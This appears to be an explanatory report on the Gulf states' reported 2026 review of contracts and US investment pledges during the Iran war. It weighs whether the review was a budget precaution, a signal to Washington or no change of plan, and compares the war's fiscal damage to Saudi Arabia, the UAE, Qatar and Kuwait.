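# The Gulf states' 2026 review of force majeure clauses and US investment commitments during the Iran war

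## What was reported in March 2026

On 5 March 2026, the sixth day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Financial Times reported that Arab governments in the Gulf were looking for ways to relieve their budgets, and that this might hurt their foreign investments. An unnamed Gulf official told the newspaper that several states had begun an internal review of their contracts and investment commitments, partly to see whether they could invoke force majeure. A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract when a specified event outside its control, such as a war, prevents it from performing.

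The story attracted attention well beyond the Gulf because three of these governments had promised the United States investments and purchases nominally worth trillions of dollars the year before.

### The funds and the pledges

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Kuwait are the four largest economies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc that also includes Bahrain and Oman. Oil and gas pay for much of what their governments do, and in good years bring in more than they spend. The governments invest these surpluses at home and abroad through state-owned funds, known as sovereign wealth funds. The main ones are the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala in the UAE, the Public Investment Fund in Saudi Arabia, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the Qatar Investment Authority.

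Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* puts the GCC states' holdings at about $6 trillion in roughly 11 funds, with an estimated $2 trillion of it in the United States. Emirati funds hold $2.9 trillion and the Kuwaiti fund over $1 trillion, according to PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute. American data give a lower figure for the US share. Callen's *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship* puts US securities held by GCC investors, public and private, at $1.3 trillion in June 2025. But the US Treasury attributes holdings to the place they are held through, such as the Cayman Islands, and Callen estimates that the true figure could be more than $400 billion higher.

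The Gulf states already own those assets. An investment pledge, by contrast, is a government's announcement that it intends to spend a stated sum on investments or purchases over some years, usually without an enforceable duty to pay. Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, and the White House published a headline figure for each country.

| Country | Headline figure | Stated period | Later addition |
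|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion (May 2025) | Four years | Raised to almost $1 trillion in November 2025 |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion "economic exchange" (May 2025) | None given | – |
| UAE | $1.4 trillion framework (March 2025) | Ten years | $200 billion of new deals in May 2025 |

The four-year period for Saudi Arabia comes from Fortune (2025), and the increase comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's November visit. The Emirati framework predates the tour; Fidelity's *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* carried the Reuters report of it in March 2025. The White House's Gulf total does not include Kuwait.

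All three packages mix investment with purchases of American goods. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia, the largest item is an arms sale of nearly $142 billion, almost double the kingdom's defence budget for that year, as Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025) pointed out. Gas turbines ($14.2 billion) and Boeing aircraft ($4.8 billion) are also American exports. Another $80 billion is money that Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber and the Saudi company DataVolt were to spend "in both countries", so it includes both American money and spending outside the United States. The clearest case of Saudi capital going to the United States is DataVolt's plan to put $20 billion into AI data centres and energy infrastructure. The priced items total about $283 billion, less than half the headline figure. The White House called its list a selection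 and did not itemise the rest.

The Qatari figures are stranger. Beside the $1.2 trillion, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Qatar has $243.5 billion of named deals, and here the items do add up:

- $96 billion for up to 210 Boeing jets for Qatar Airways
- up to $97 billion of projects won by the American engineering firm Parsons
- $8.5 billion of energy projects for another American contractor, McDermott
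- about $3 billion of drones and counter-drone systems
- a statement of intent worth $38 billion, covering defence purchases and support for the American air base at Al Udeid
- up to $1 billion for a joint venture in quantum computing

Only the last of these is an investment in the ordinary sense. Trade between the two countries came to $5.64 billion in 2024, so a $1.2 trillion "exchange" would equal more than two hundred years of trade at that rate.

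The UAE's package includes more real investment. The White House (2025) listed a $4 billion aluminium smelter in Oklahoma and a commitment of $10 billion, with $20 billion to follow, for a fleet of small nuclear reactors starting in Michigan. The UAE also pledged to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. But the same list includes $14.5 billion of aircraft for Etihad Airways and a cloud-computing scheme whose expected $181 billion benefit would go to the UAE's economy.

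Published totals vary widely because they combine these figures differently. The Financial Times wrote in 2026 of "hundreds of billions", which is consistent with all the other totals. The White House reached "over $2 trillion" in May 2025 by adding the Saudi $600 billion, the Qatari $1.2 trillion and the new Emirati $200 billion. The breakdown it gave Fortune also included Qatar's $243.5 billion of deals, for a total of $2.24 trillion. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* gives roughly $2.5 trillion and calls it "technology investments", although the pledges include airliners and gas turbines. Callen's total is $3.4 trillion because it also counts the UAE's earlier framework. Using the larger Saudi figure from November would raise that to about $3.8 trillion.

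But that increase cannot explain every total near $4 trillion. The Arab American News gave "nearly $4 trillion" for the tour itself. *$4 trillion Gulf investments pledged in US over 3 years* (Al-Harami, 2025) gave the $4 trillion figure in May, six months before the Saudis raised their pledge. It also gave a three-year period, which matches none of the three countries' pledges. By then Trump was putting the Gulf's spending at $5.1 trillion, and he said before a meeting with House Republicans that it would probably reach $7 trillion. The White House did not answer when reporters asked where those figures came from.

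These totals are high compared with what the Gulf actually invests. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that seven of the largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion in 2025. The original Saudi pledge implies $150 billion a year in the United States alone, and the Emirati framework another $140 billion. The comparison is rough because purchases by airlines and defence ministries don't go through the funds. It still suggests that the Gulf would probably have fallen short of the pledges even without a war, and Callen notes doubts that the three countries could meet them in full. A shortfall after March 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the review changed anything.

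### The course of the war

Most of the dates below come from Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region.
- **3 March:** An Iranian naval commander declared the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, to be under Iran's full control.
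- **8 April:** The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire. Talks in Islamabad failed three days later, and on 12 April Trump announced a naval blockade.
- **18 June:** The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding, a framework that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.
- **8 July:** The United States struck 80 Iranian targets, Iran attacked US sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump said the ceasefire was over.
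- **17 August:** The 60 days ran out without an agreement.
- **30 August:** After a month's lull, US forces hit rocket launchers on an island in the strait, and further strikes followed within two days, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *US says it's hitting targets in Iran as hostilities flare again* (2026).
- **Early December:** Talks remained stalled and the blockade was still in force, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported, although the two sides had not gone back to the intense fighting of the first weeks.

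Both press reports about the review date from the first weeks of the war, before any ceasefire. The official who spoke to the Financial Times warned that the pressure on commitments would be felt especially if the war and its costs went on "at the same pace". The war continued, but at a slower pace.

### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times article is behind a paywall. The fullest free version is *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026), which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published on 7 March.

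Almost all of that version's information about the review comes from one person, "a Gulf official" whose country is not stated. Reuters summarised the story on the day it appeared and could not immediately verify it. Reuters also noted that the Financial Times had not disclosed the official's name or position. That note appears in the copy that an Argentine oil-industry site ran as GAPP's *Gulf states could review investments due to financial strains*.

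The official made two statements that most later accounts have combined. The official said that three of the four big Gulf economies had "jointly discussed" the strains on their budgets, but declined to say which three. The official also said that "a number of Gulf countries" had begun the review. In the wording that Dawn printed, the official never says that three countries were reviewing, or that they were the same ones that had held the discussions. That is an inference, though it is the natural reading and a sub-heading in Dawn adopts it. Kuwait was the only one of the four outside the 2025 pledges, so at least two of the three states in those discussions had made pledges to Washington.

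The official said the strain "could" affect investment pledges to foreign states or companies, sports sponsorships, contracts with businesses and investors, and sales of holdings. Force majeure was mentioned in connection with "current contracts", while the review covered "current and future investment commitments" separately. A government needs no legal ground to drop a pledge that creates no duty to pay, but it would need one to stop paying into a capital commitment, which is a signed promise to pay money into a fund, company or project when called on.

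The official described the step as precautionary, although Dawn puts that word outside the quotation marks, so it may be the newspaper's paraphrase. The reasons the official gave, however, were strains "these countries are facing" already: lower income from energy because of reduced output or the inability to ship, lost revenue from tourism and aviation, and higher defence spending. People have since disagreed about whether the step was routine or a hint aimed at Washington.

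A second unnamed source, an adviser to a Gulf government, told the Financial Times that the prospect of an investment review had caught the White House's attention. The newspaper cited no American source for this. The Financial Times also observed that a threat to US investments might push Trump towards diplomacy, but it quoted neither source saying so.

The article also mentioned an actual declaration of force majeure, which has caused some confusion. Qatar had declared force majeure that same week for its liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it, after a drone attack stopped production at its main plant. Qatar did so as a seller that could not deliver, whereas the review concerned states as investors and sponsors, which might prefer not to pay.

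### The Reuters report

Six days later, Mills, Uppal and Maccioni published a longer account for Reuters. They again relied on a single Gulf official, who asked for anonymity and would not name the states. The official said that "three of the big four economies in the GCC" were assessing current and future investments and sponsorships in case of a long war, and that a review of sovereign wealth fund strategies had already started. Possible outcomes included reversing pledges and selling assets.

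The two reports might rely on different officials or on the same one. Neither report rules out a single official, so it would be rash to treat the Reuters report as independent confirmation.

Reuters added that the reassessment covered global holdings, not only American ones, according to the official. To illustrate the Gulf's reach and what was at stake, it listed an Emirati agreement to invest up to $50 billion in Canada, a $30 billion Qatari development on Egypt's Mediterranean coast, and sponsorships in Formula 1, tennis and the football World Cup. It did not report that any state had singled these out for cuts.

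The two accounts seem to conflict on whether the states were working together. The Financial Times reported that the three states were discussing their problems jointly, while the official told Reuters that the assessments were "not coordinated". However, Reuters also reported talks between high-level government representatives, and the Financial Times's official called the review "internal". Both sets of quotations are consistent with governments discussing a common problem but assessing it separately, and not with a Gulf bloc preparing a joint withdrawal.

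The Reuters report of 11 March does not mention force majeure, so the claim that Gulf states were looking at using it to get out of contracts rests on one sentence from one anonymous official. Other outlets have repeated that sentence many times.

Reuters also asked the governments. The UAE's foreign ministry said on the record that there was "no change to investment plans or long-term economic priorities". A Saudi source said the Public Investment Fund was not expected to revise its long-term plans. Qatar's finance ministry did not respond, and Reuters could not get a comment from Kuwait. Neither the Emirati nor the Saudi answer rules out a review, since a government can study its options without changing its plans. If neither country was reviewing anything, only two of the four could have been, and the official had said three.

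### What the retellings got wrong

The story changed as other outlets repeated it. Al-Khabar Al-Yemeni's *Financial Times* (2026) reported that all four economies had held the joint discussions. IBTimes UK named all four as having begun a review of financial agreements "with Washington". Siasat's *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget* referred to only three of the four in its text, under a headline about withdrawing investments from the US. The New Arab's *US-Israel war on Iran could force GCC states to mull investments* (2026) stayed closer to the original, reporting that three unnamed states might have to rethink their overseas investments.

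Neither the Financial Times, in the version Dawn printed, nor Reuters named a state conducting the review or identified an American contract under examination. The official who spoke to Reuters said three of the four states were involved, while the Financial Times quoted only "a number of Gulf countries". The Financial Times listed pledges, sponsorships, business contracts and holdings anywhere in the world; the phrase "agreements with Washington" is later writers' interpretation. No government announced a withdrawal, and the UAE, the only one to speak on the record, said its plans had not changed.

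## Three readings of the review: a budget precaution, a message to Washington, or no change of plan

The only people inside a government who described the review did so anonymously, so outsiders have had to infer its purpose. Most have concluded that it was a budget precaution, a message to Washington, or talk that changed nobody's plans.

### A budget precaution

The simplest reading is that the officials meant what they said. Nobody knew how long the war would last, and a finance ministry that was losing income would want to know which payments it could put off. The official who spoke to Mills and colleagues said that after the war, governments would "see the balance sheet and then figure out how to cover the losses". On this reading, the March review produced a list of options, and any cuts would come later.

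Jahangir Aka, who runs an advisory firm in London, told the same reporters that he expected governments to begin by making new commitments more slowly and holding off sending money abroad until they understood the damage. He did not expect them to start by selling foreign assets, because those assets were still earning income while the war damaged business at home. Before unwinding any investment, they would ask whether the money could do more good locally. This was an informed forecast, and Aka did not claim to know of any decision.

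The range of possible outcomes for Gulf finances was also unusually wide in early March. *Gulf's $5 trillion funds face sharply different outcomes from conflict* (Martin, 2026) described scenarios from Global SWF, a research firm that tracks sovereign wealth funds. In the scenario the firm considered most likely, the Strait of Hormuz reopened, oil prices stayed high, and Gulf governments could repair the damage, rearm and still have a surplus to invest abroad. In another, a long closure forced them to draw on their funds to cover deficits. A government facing anything from a windfall to a deficit has good reason to check its contracts, whatever it thinks of Trump, and may find a few months later that it doesn't need to cut anything.

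Qatar's finance minister, Ali bin Ahmed Al Kuwari, came closest to describing such a precaution on the record. In a May interview, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Part 1* (2026), he said that the war "does not change our plans", but also that Qatar had done "some fiscal tightening for certain projects" and had to "rebase" some of them and their start dates. He seems to have meant projects at home, since he said Qatar had committed more than $10 billion to investments since the war began, mostly in the United States. He did not mention force majeure, but his answers show how a government can postpone spending and still truthfully say that its plans are the same.

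A budget precaution alone does not explain why anyone told the press. A finance ministry can review its contracts in private, and news of a review could frighten the foreign investors the Gulf states were trying to keep.

### A message to Washington

The leak makes more sense if the Gulf states wanted Washington to hear about the review. Trump had treated the 2025 pledges as a personal triumph, so a hint that they were in doubt would reach him faster than most diplomatic complaints. investingLive, a news site for financial traders, wrote that the Financial Times story was "undoubtedly" aimed at getting the United States to pay for the Gulf's defence or seek peace, and that someone had "likely floated" it to get Trump's attention.

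The site offered no source for this. It mainly argued that the budget crunch looked doubtful, because rising oil prices would help the Gulf states and the blockage of Qatar's exports should be temporary. If so, the official's stated reason would look like a cover story. But high prices help only governments that can export their oil and gas. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had pipelines that bypassed the strait, while Qatar had no such route for its LNG. The short post also suggested, again without evidence, that the leaks might have been made at Iran's request, so it is best treated as a trader's quick guess.

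The Financial Times had made a weaker claim. It said a pullback might push Trump towards diplomacy, but did not say the Gulf states intended that effect.

A Reuters column, *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump*, argued more carefully that Gulf leaders were unlikely to criticise Trump openly but had reason to feel let down after spending heavily to win his goodwill. Qatar had given him a Boeing 747. Entities linked to a senior Abu Dhabi royal had bought into the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had together put $24 billion into Paramount Skydance's bid for Warner Bros Discovery, a bid backed by the Trump-aligned Ellison family. Some Gulf states had then advised Trump against striking Iran, but he had gone ahead.

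According to the column, leaving the Paramount deal would be a pointed snub, but the law makes it very hard to escape a nearly completed purchase. The 2025 pledges would be easier to drop, since only a minority came with specific contracts. A $4 billion American venture by the Saudi company SURJ Sports Investment, for example, looked less important to the kingdom's strategy than chips or defence. Even so, the column described covering losses as the main reason for the review, and sending a message as a possible second use.

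The most open sign of Gulf anger came on 5 March, when Khalaf al-Habtoor, a Dubai property billionaire, asked Trump on X who had given him "the authority to drag our region into a war" with Iran. The Financial Times, as reprinted in Dawn, saw the post as reflecting wider Gulf frustration. Al-Habtoor holds no government office, but Middle East Eye's *'Funding peace or war?'* pointed out that he is close to ruling circles, that the UAE tightly controls what people of his standing say in public, and that he had no record of criticising Trump. New Lines Magazine's *Emirati Billionaire Questions Iran War as Dubai Influencers Shape Public Narrative* (2026) reported that people were asking whether the country's rulers had approved the message.

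What happened next makes that less likely. The post disappeared within days, and a second one, which rejected US Senator Lindsey Graham's call for the Gulf states to join the war, seemed to have gone within hours, according to Middle East Eye. Storey's *Emirati tycoon's criticism of Trump mysteriously disappears* reports that al-Habtoor had moved on to praising the rain clouds over the Emirates. He later told the Washington Post that friends in both countries had asked him not to endanger relations between the two, and that he blamed Trump for the war but "the Iranians more", according to NDTV's *UAE Billionaire Explains Trump Post, Why He Deleted It Later*. A government could let a message circulate and then have it removed, but the more ordinary explanation is that al-Habtoor was angry and somebody asked him to stop.

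When he complained about money, he was asking what had become of the billions that Gulf states had contributed to Trump's Board of Peace, a body meant to govern and rebuild Gaza. Those contributions were separate from the investment pledges. So his post is good evidence that influential people in the Gulf were angry with Washington, but not that anyone planned to use the pledges to show it.

Gulf leaders' reported advice to Trump is a bigger problem for the idea that the Gulf was using its money to stop the war. After four weeks of fighting, Cook (2026) wrote in *Gulf Leaders Didn't Want the Iran War* that they had complained in private but had not pressed him to halt the attacks. They had advised him not to finish too early, because they feared being left beside an Iran that could still close the strait. If Cook is right, a threat to the pledges was more likely a request for protection or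 compensation than a demand for peace.

### No change of plan

By 11 March, the UAE's foreign ministry and an unnamed Saudi source had told Reuters that long-term investment plans had not changed. Over the next two months, officials and fund managers said much the same, usually under their own names and often to Americans.

Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, was the most active. On 17 March 2026 he wrote in *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community* that the $1.4 trillion framework "will stay on track with plans to accelerate deployment and funding". Eight days later he called the commitment "firm" in a Wall Street Journal article, *The UAE Stands Up to Iran*. In the same article he wrote that "a simple cease-fire isn't enough", which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use Emirati money to end the war quickly.

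Al Otaiba's job was to keep the support of American business. The letter to the US-UAE Business Council asked members to pass it on to their boards and customers, and called their continued confidence "vital". A lobbying firm, American Defense International, distributed Al Otaiba's newspaper article on the embassy's behalf. His message at an online briefing on 31 March was also about money, but it promised companies a reward for staying. He told more than 600 people that partners who "stuck with us" would see "stronger commitments from the U.A.E.", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Briefs Business Community on U.A.E. Resilience, U.S. Partnership* (2026).

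Another Emirati envoy, Jafar (2026), opened *The Relationship Between America and the U.A.E. Needs an Upgrade*, published in the New York Times on 13 April, with the $1.4 trillion pledge, using it to support the case for closer ties.

Saudi Arabia gave its assurance on 26 March, when Yasir Al Rumayyan, governor of the Public Investment Fund, told a Saudi-backed investment conference in Miami that the fund "remains committed to its investments around the world", as Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF Commits to Global Investments Despite Iran War* (2026) reported. Trump spoke at the same event. Semafor noted that the kingdom's car industry and new airline rely on US firms, and that its AI plans need American chips, expertise and customers.

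Gulf fund managers also had to reassure the private investment firms that depend heavily on their money. At the Milken conference in May, these firms kept asking Camilla Languille, who runs private equity at Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, whether the money would keep coming. "The strategy does not change," she said in Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms' Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026). Mubadala's chief executive, Al Mubarak (2026), had been slightly more guarded in a March letter, describing the fund as "adapting to near-term uncertainty".

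The UAE's investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, told AFP (2026) on 6 May that the country's funds "continue to deploy that capital actively at home and abroad". He gave no amounts, including for the United States. That same week the industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, called investing at home "a priority". Both statements can be true, but a fund that invests more in the Emirates has less to invest abroad unless its income grows.

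All these speakers would have said roughly the same thing whether or not their governments were reviewing contracts, so their assurances are weak evidence about whether a review took place. They are somewhat better evidence of what the governments meant to do. The UAE wanted American chips, weapons and investors, which gave it a reason to keep investing as well as to promise that it would. Semafor reported that in June Mubadala's chief executive pledged faster US investment on a visit to Washington, where he met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had approved AI chip sales to the Gulf. In July the UAE Embassy welcomed an American decision to upgrade the UAE's export-control status. Neither event proves a bargain, but a country seeking such favours would take a risk by withdrawing its money.

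The promises were also easy to keep for the time being, because a ten-year framework can stay "on track" through a year in which little money moves. Al Kuwari used similarly flexible language when his interviewer asked about Qatar's $1.2 trillion, calling it an "economic partnership" with a long horizon and saying that most of it had "already materialized". Given the size of Qatar's trade with the United States, that can be true only by a very generous count.

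### How the readings overlap

The Gulf states wanted different things from the war. Axios' *The year that shook the Gulf* (2026) reported that the Emirati president lobbied against the attack but, once it began, wanted a fight to the finish. The Saudi crown prince favoured the war at first, then looked for a way out as the damage to his economy became clear. Qatar's gas exports had suffered badly, and Storey mentions reports that Qatar and Kuwait were pushing for diplomacy.

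A plea for peace would have suited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait much better than the UAE. If those were the three of the four states involved, the UAE's denial would be true. This is only a guess, though, and the Saudi source's answer counts against it. It is safer to say that one government may have been worried about cash while another wanted to be heard and a third carried on as before. Regional totals can hide such differences. Hancock (2026), in *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf's...*, reported in June that Gulf funds had collectively stepped up their dealmaking, but some funds may not have.

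A single government could also have had two motives. It might begin a review because its income had fallen, and an official might then tell a journalist about the review so that Washington would notice. The signal would carry little risk, and the government could deny it. If the war then eased, or Washington offered help, the government could leave its plans unchanged.

### What each reading predicts

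The readings differ more clearly in what should have happened after March.

| | Budget precaution | Message to Washington | No change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the shortfall** | Large, or likely to become so if the war went on | Could be modest, as long as the threat was believable | Small enough for reserves and borrowing to cover |
| **Use of the clauses** | Governments invoke them where a contract is costly and the wording fits, in any country | Officials talk about them but avoid using them against American partners | Governments do not use them to escape investments |
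| **Movement of money** | New commitments slow first, worldwide; sales come later, if at all | Delays fall mainly on American pledges and end if Washington gives something | Investment continues at about its earlier pace |
| **US policy** | No particular change because of the review | Washington offers help or changes its approach to the war, with the pledges in mind | No particular change because of the review |

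Some outcomes would fit more than one reading. If the shortfall turned out small, a government that had taken a precaution would behave just like one that had never considered cuts. Only a serious loss of income would show the difference, so the state of Gulf finances matters a great deal in telling the two apart.

The reading of the review as a message to Washington is harder to test. Steady investment does not refute it, because a government has no need to carry out a threat that works. American inaction would not refute it either, since Washington may ignore a real threat. Nor would American help prove it, because the United States had its own reasons to support allies under attack. The best evidence would be a record of Gulf officials raising the pledges with the White House, or a delay to American projects that ended once Washington made a concession.

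## How badly the war hurt Gulf public finances

The war hurt all four large Gulf economies, but very unevenly. Qatar and Kuwait had no way to export around the Strait of Hormuz, and the latest forecasts show both economies shrinking by roughly 15% in 2026. Saudi Arabia could send much of its oil across the country by pipeline, and by autumn its state oil company, Aramco, was reporting higher profits. The UAE fell in between. The explanation that the review was a budget precaution is therefore much more convincing for some of these governments than for others.

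### From the strait to the budget

By 16 April, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had "come close to a standstill", according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in a *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). A country that can't ship its oil can store it for a while, but it has to shut its wells once the tanks are full, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics warned in *Iran war set to push GCC economies into recession* (2026). Several states had already started shutting wells when another firm, Capital Economics, published *Gulf to suffer steep falls in GDP amid Iran war*. The firm expected output to take time to recover even if the war was short. The IMF estimated in April that strikes and precautionary shutdowns had together cut output by about 13 million barrels a day.

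Iranian strikes also damaged the plants themselves. The most expensive damage was at Ras Laffan in Qatar, which supplied about a fifth of the world's LNG and will take years to recover fully, according to Export Finance Australia's *GCC—Underlying resilience cushions conflict impacts*. QatarEnergy, the state company that declared force majeure on its deliveries in March, expects repairs to take three to five years, Cabral reported in *Qatar's economy to jump 15 per cent in 2027* (2026). Iran also struck Ras Tanura, a refinery and export terminal on Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast.

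Gulf air defences, with American help, intercepted most of the missiles and drones. Those that got through hit energy sites, airports, hotels, apartment blocks and ports, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and some struck data centres. In the UAE, a strike stopped production at the al-Taweelah plant of Emirates Global Aluminium, the Middle East's largest metal producer. Two Emirati sovereign wealth funds own the company, according to Arab Center Washington DC, so the funds that were supposed to cushion the shock were also losing income because of it.

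The war hurt tourism and aviation immediately. Dubai's international airport had closed by 1 March, the second day of the war. A photograph in Noovo Info's *Conflit au Moyen-Orient* (2026) shows Emirates airliners parked there with smoke from an Iranian strike behind them. Organisers postponed Formula 1 races and conferences. The UAE was especially exposed because so much of its economy depends on people and goods passing through. Its direct oil losses in the first month were about $3 billion, less than Saudi Arabia's, but Ynet's *One month into Iran war, Gulf states lose about 1% of GDP* described the harm to aviation, logistics and trade as the "real damage". Some of these losses reach government budgets directly because Gulf governments own airlines, airports and ports.

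Meanwhile, spending rose because governments had to replace weapons, repair damage and support businesses. Dubai, for example, set up a $272 million relief fund. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, expects the Gulf states to spend between $380 billion and $400 billion on infrastructure and defence by 2030. That forecast does not separate defence from infrastructure, or war-related spending from the rest, so it is only a rough guide to the extra military cost.

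The war's effect on a budget is easiest to see in Qatar. In March, the think tank Chatham House estimated the cost of a month without LNG exports at a "relatively modest" $4 billion in *The Iran war is exacting a heavy toll* (2026). It assumed 6 million tonnes of lost sales at $14 per million British thermal units, and thought Qatar could easily recoup the money once business returned to normal.

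Qatar's deficit more than doubled to €5 billion in the second quarter, according to Euronews' *Qatar's budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption* (2026). In the third quarter it was 22.8 billion riyals, or about $6.3 billion, according to finance ministry figures in The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026). The two deficits total roughly $12 billion, not much more than the $10 billion Qatar had committed to new investments since the war began, according to its finance minister in May. A country with a large sovereign wealth fund can run a deficit and keep investing abroad, so the deficit alone doesn't show that Qatar had to cut anything.

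Most of this damage had not yet happened when the Financial Times published its story on the sixth day of the war. Even after a month of war, Ynet put the Gulf's losses at only about 1% of GDP. The official described strains the states were already facing, but a review that early was mostly a response to losses they feared.

### Why a higher oil price helped some states and not others

Brent crude, the international benchmark, was around $73 a barrel when the war began, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*. It peaked at $118 in the spring and was about $95 in late November. Whether a government gained from the higher prices depended on how much oil it could still deliver.

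Take two imaginary exporters. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual state.

- **No way around the strait:** The first country exported 2 million barrels a day before the war and earned $146 million a day at $73. The closure cuts its exports to 0.2 million barrels. Even at $110 a barrel, it now earns only $22 million a day, a fall of 85%.
- **A pipeline to another coast:** The second exported 7 million barrels a day and earned $511 million. It can still deliver 5 million through the pipeline, and at $110 these bring in $550 million a day. It sells 2 million fewer barrels and earns 8% more.

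To earn as much as before, a country has to keep a share of its export volume equal to the old price divided by the new one. That share is about 66% at $110 and 77% at $95. The second country keeps only 71%, so at the November price of $95 it would earn $475 million a day, less than before the war. The example leaves out its extra freight, insurance and repair costs.

Saudi Arabia is the closest real case to the second country, because its east-west pipeline carries crude to the Red Sea. But tankers going from there to Asia normally pass through the Bab el-Mandeb strait, and Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis restricted access to it after entering the war in July. Aramco's third-quarter net profit still rose by 34.6%, according to The Brussels Times' *US-Iran war has caused over $200 billion in damage in the Gulf* (2026). The Saudi state owns most of Aramco and taxes it, so a good part of the gain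 should reach the treasury.

The UAE has a pipeline to Fujairah, a port outside the Strait of Hormuz, but it can carry only part of the country's oil. Oxford Economics grouped the UAE with Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain as countries hurt because they could not reroute exports. Iran also attacked Emirati tankers in the strait. In September Anwar Gargash, an adviser to the Emirati president, said the country was building more routes so that its exports would not be "held hostage", according to Al-Monitor's *UAE says its energy exports will not be 'held hostage'* (2026).

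The others had not already built such routes. Bousso, in *Gulf exporters' quest to bypass Hormuz will reshape the region* (2026), recalled that experts had long regarded a closure as a doomsday event that would never happen, because they assumed that it would take a massive military effort and that Iran would not want to cut off its own exports.

### The four states compared

The table below compares the estimated economic damage to each state with the funds it can draw on. The Goldman Sachs estimates come from RANE's *Gulf Arab States Shaken by Iran War Plan Economic Pivot* (2026). The IMF's October forecasts come from Gulam's *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction* (2026) for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026) for Qatar and Kuwait. The fund sizes are the PISM figures given earlier.

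| | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Qatar | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Route avoiding Hormuz** | Pipeline to the Red Sea | Pipeline to Fujairah, for part of its oil | None for LNG | None |
| **GDP lost in a two-month closure (Goldman Sachs, March)** | 3–5% | 3–5% | Up to 14% | Up to 14% |
| **Real GDP growth in 2026 (IMF, October)** | −3.3% | −3.9% | −15.6% | −16.7% |
| **Budget in 2026** | $44 billion deficit planned before the war | – | Deficits of €5 billion (second quarter) and $6.3 billion (third) | – |
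| **Reserves and borrowing** | Public debt expected to reach about $430 billion | Funds of $2.9 trillion; very cheap borrowing in March | AA credit rating affirmed in autumn | Fund of over $1 trillion |

The growth figures are a poor guide to government income. Real GDP measures output at constant prices, so it falls when a country produces less oil, even if the remaining barrels sell for more. Saudi Arabia can therefore have a shrinking economy and a more profitable oil company in the same year. In Qatar and Kuwait, volumes fell too far for any plausible price to make up the loss.

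Kuwait has the deepest forecast contraction of the four states, but its fund is worth several years of national output. Saudi Arabia has the smallest financial reserves to draw on, even though its forecast contraction is the mildest. It was already planning to borrow in 2026, with a deficit of 3.3% of GDP, and oil still provides about 54% of state revenue, according to Ynet. Saudi commercial banks also owed foreigners $57 billion more at the end of January than they held abroad. Chatham House expected foreign lenders to reassess Saudi risk even if oil exports recovered within months.

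Saudi Arabia and Qatar had different reasons to review their commitments in March. Saudi Arabia's budget had little room for a bad year, and Qatar was clearly heading into a bad year. Of the three countries that had made pledges to Washington, the UAE had the weakest budgetary reason for a review, which fits its early and repeated denials that anything had changed.

Outside oil and gas, Gulf economies fared better than images of burning airports suggest. Qatar's non-energy activity grew by about 3% in the first half of the year, according to Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar's 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026). The UAE had more trouble. Hiring there fell faster than at any time since the early months of the pandemic, and the opening of a multibillion-dollar Wynn resort was delayed, as NOTUS's *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* reported in September. Sergie's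 *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock* (2026) describes Oman as the exception. It had carried out economic reforms before the war and came through relatively unscathed, and the IMF expects its economy to grow by 4.1%.

### How the forecasts got worse

Forecasters kept expecting the war to end sooner than it did. On 11 March, the day Reuters published its account of the review, Oxford Economics' *Impact of the Iran war on GCC economies* (2026) still forecast growth for the bloc, with a recovery starting in the second half of the year. By the end of the month, the firm expected a recession in the first half. The IMF's April forecast was more optimistic because the IMF assumed exports would return to normal by the middle of the year.

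| Forecast | GCC growth in 2026 | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | 4.3% | No war |
| Oxford Economics, 11 March | 2.6% | Gradual recovery from the second half of 2026 |
| Oxford Economics, 30 March | −0.2% | A war extending into a second month, with some risk of a longer one |
| IMF, April | 2% | Exports back to normal by mid-year |
| IMF, October 2026 | −4.8% | Hormuz begins reopening in March 2027 |

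The 4.8% contraction reported in Nagraj's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026) is 6.8 percentage points below the IMF's April forecast. While the first wells were shutting, Capital Economics predicted a fall of at least 5–10%, which now looks close, if slightly too pessimistic.

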